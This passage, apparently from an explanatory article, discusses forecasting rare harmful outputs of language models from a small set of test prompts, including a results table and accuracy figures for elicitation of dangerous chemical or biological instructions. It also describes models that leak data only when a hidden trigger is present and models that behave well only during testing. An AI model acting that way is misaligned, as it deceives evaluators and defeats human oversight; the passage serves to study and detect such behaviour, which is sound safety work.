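| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect such a trend for many distributions, though not all. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

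The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and they also need some test prompts that come close to eliciting the behaviour. If a model leaks data only when a trigger is present and no test prompt comes close to containing it, the ten highest probabilities come from unrelated prompts, so the trend through them carries no information about the trigger.

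Wu and Hilton suggest a way around this for models that might behave well only during testing. A tester would build an input distribution broad enough to give every input the model could meet in use some probability, however small, and then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on it. The estimator would have to work for very small probabilities. On random inputs, the earlier trigger with 40 yes/no features is about a thousand times rarer than the rarest event in their benchmark.
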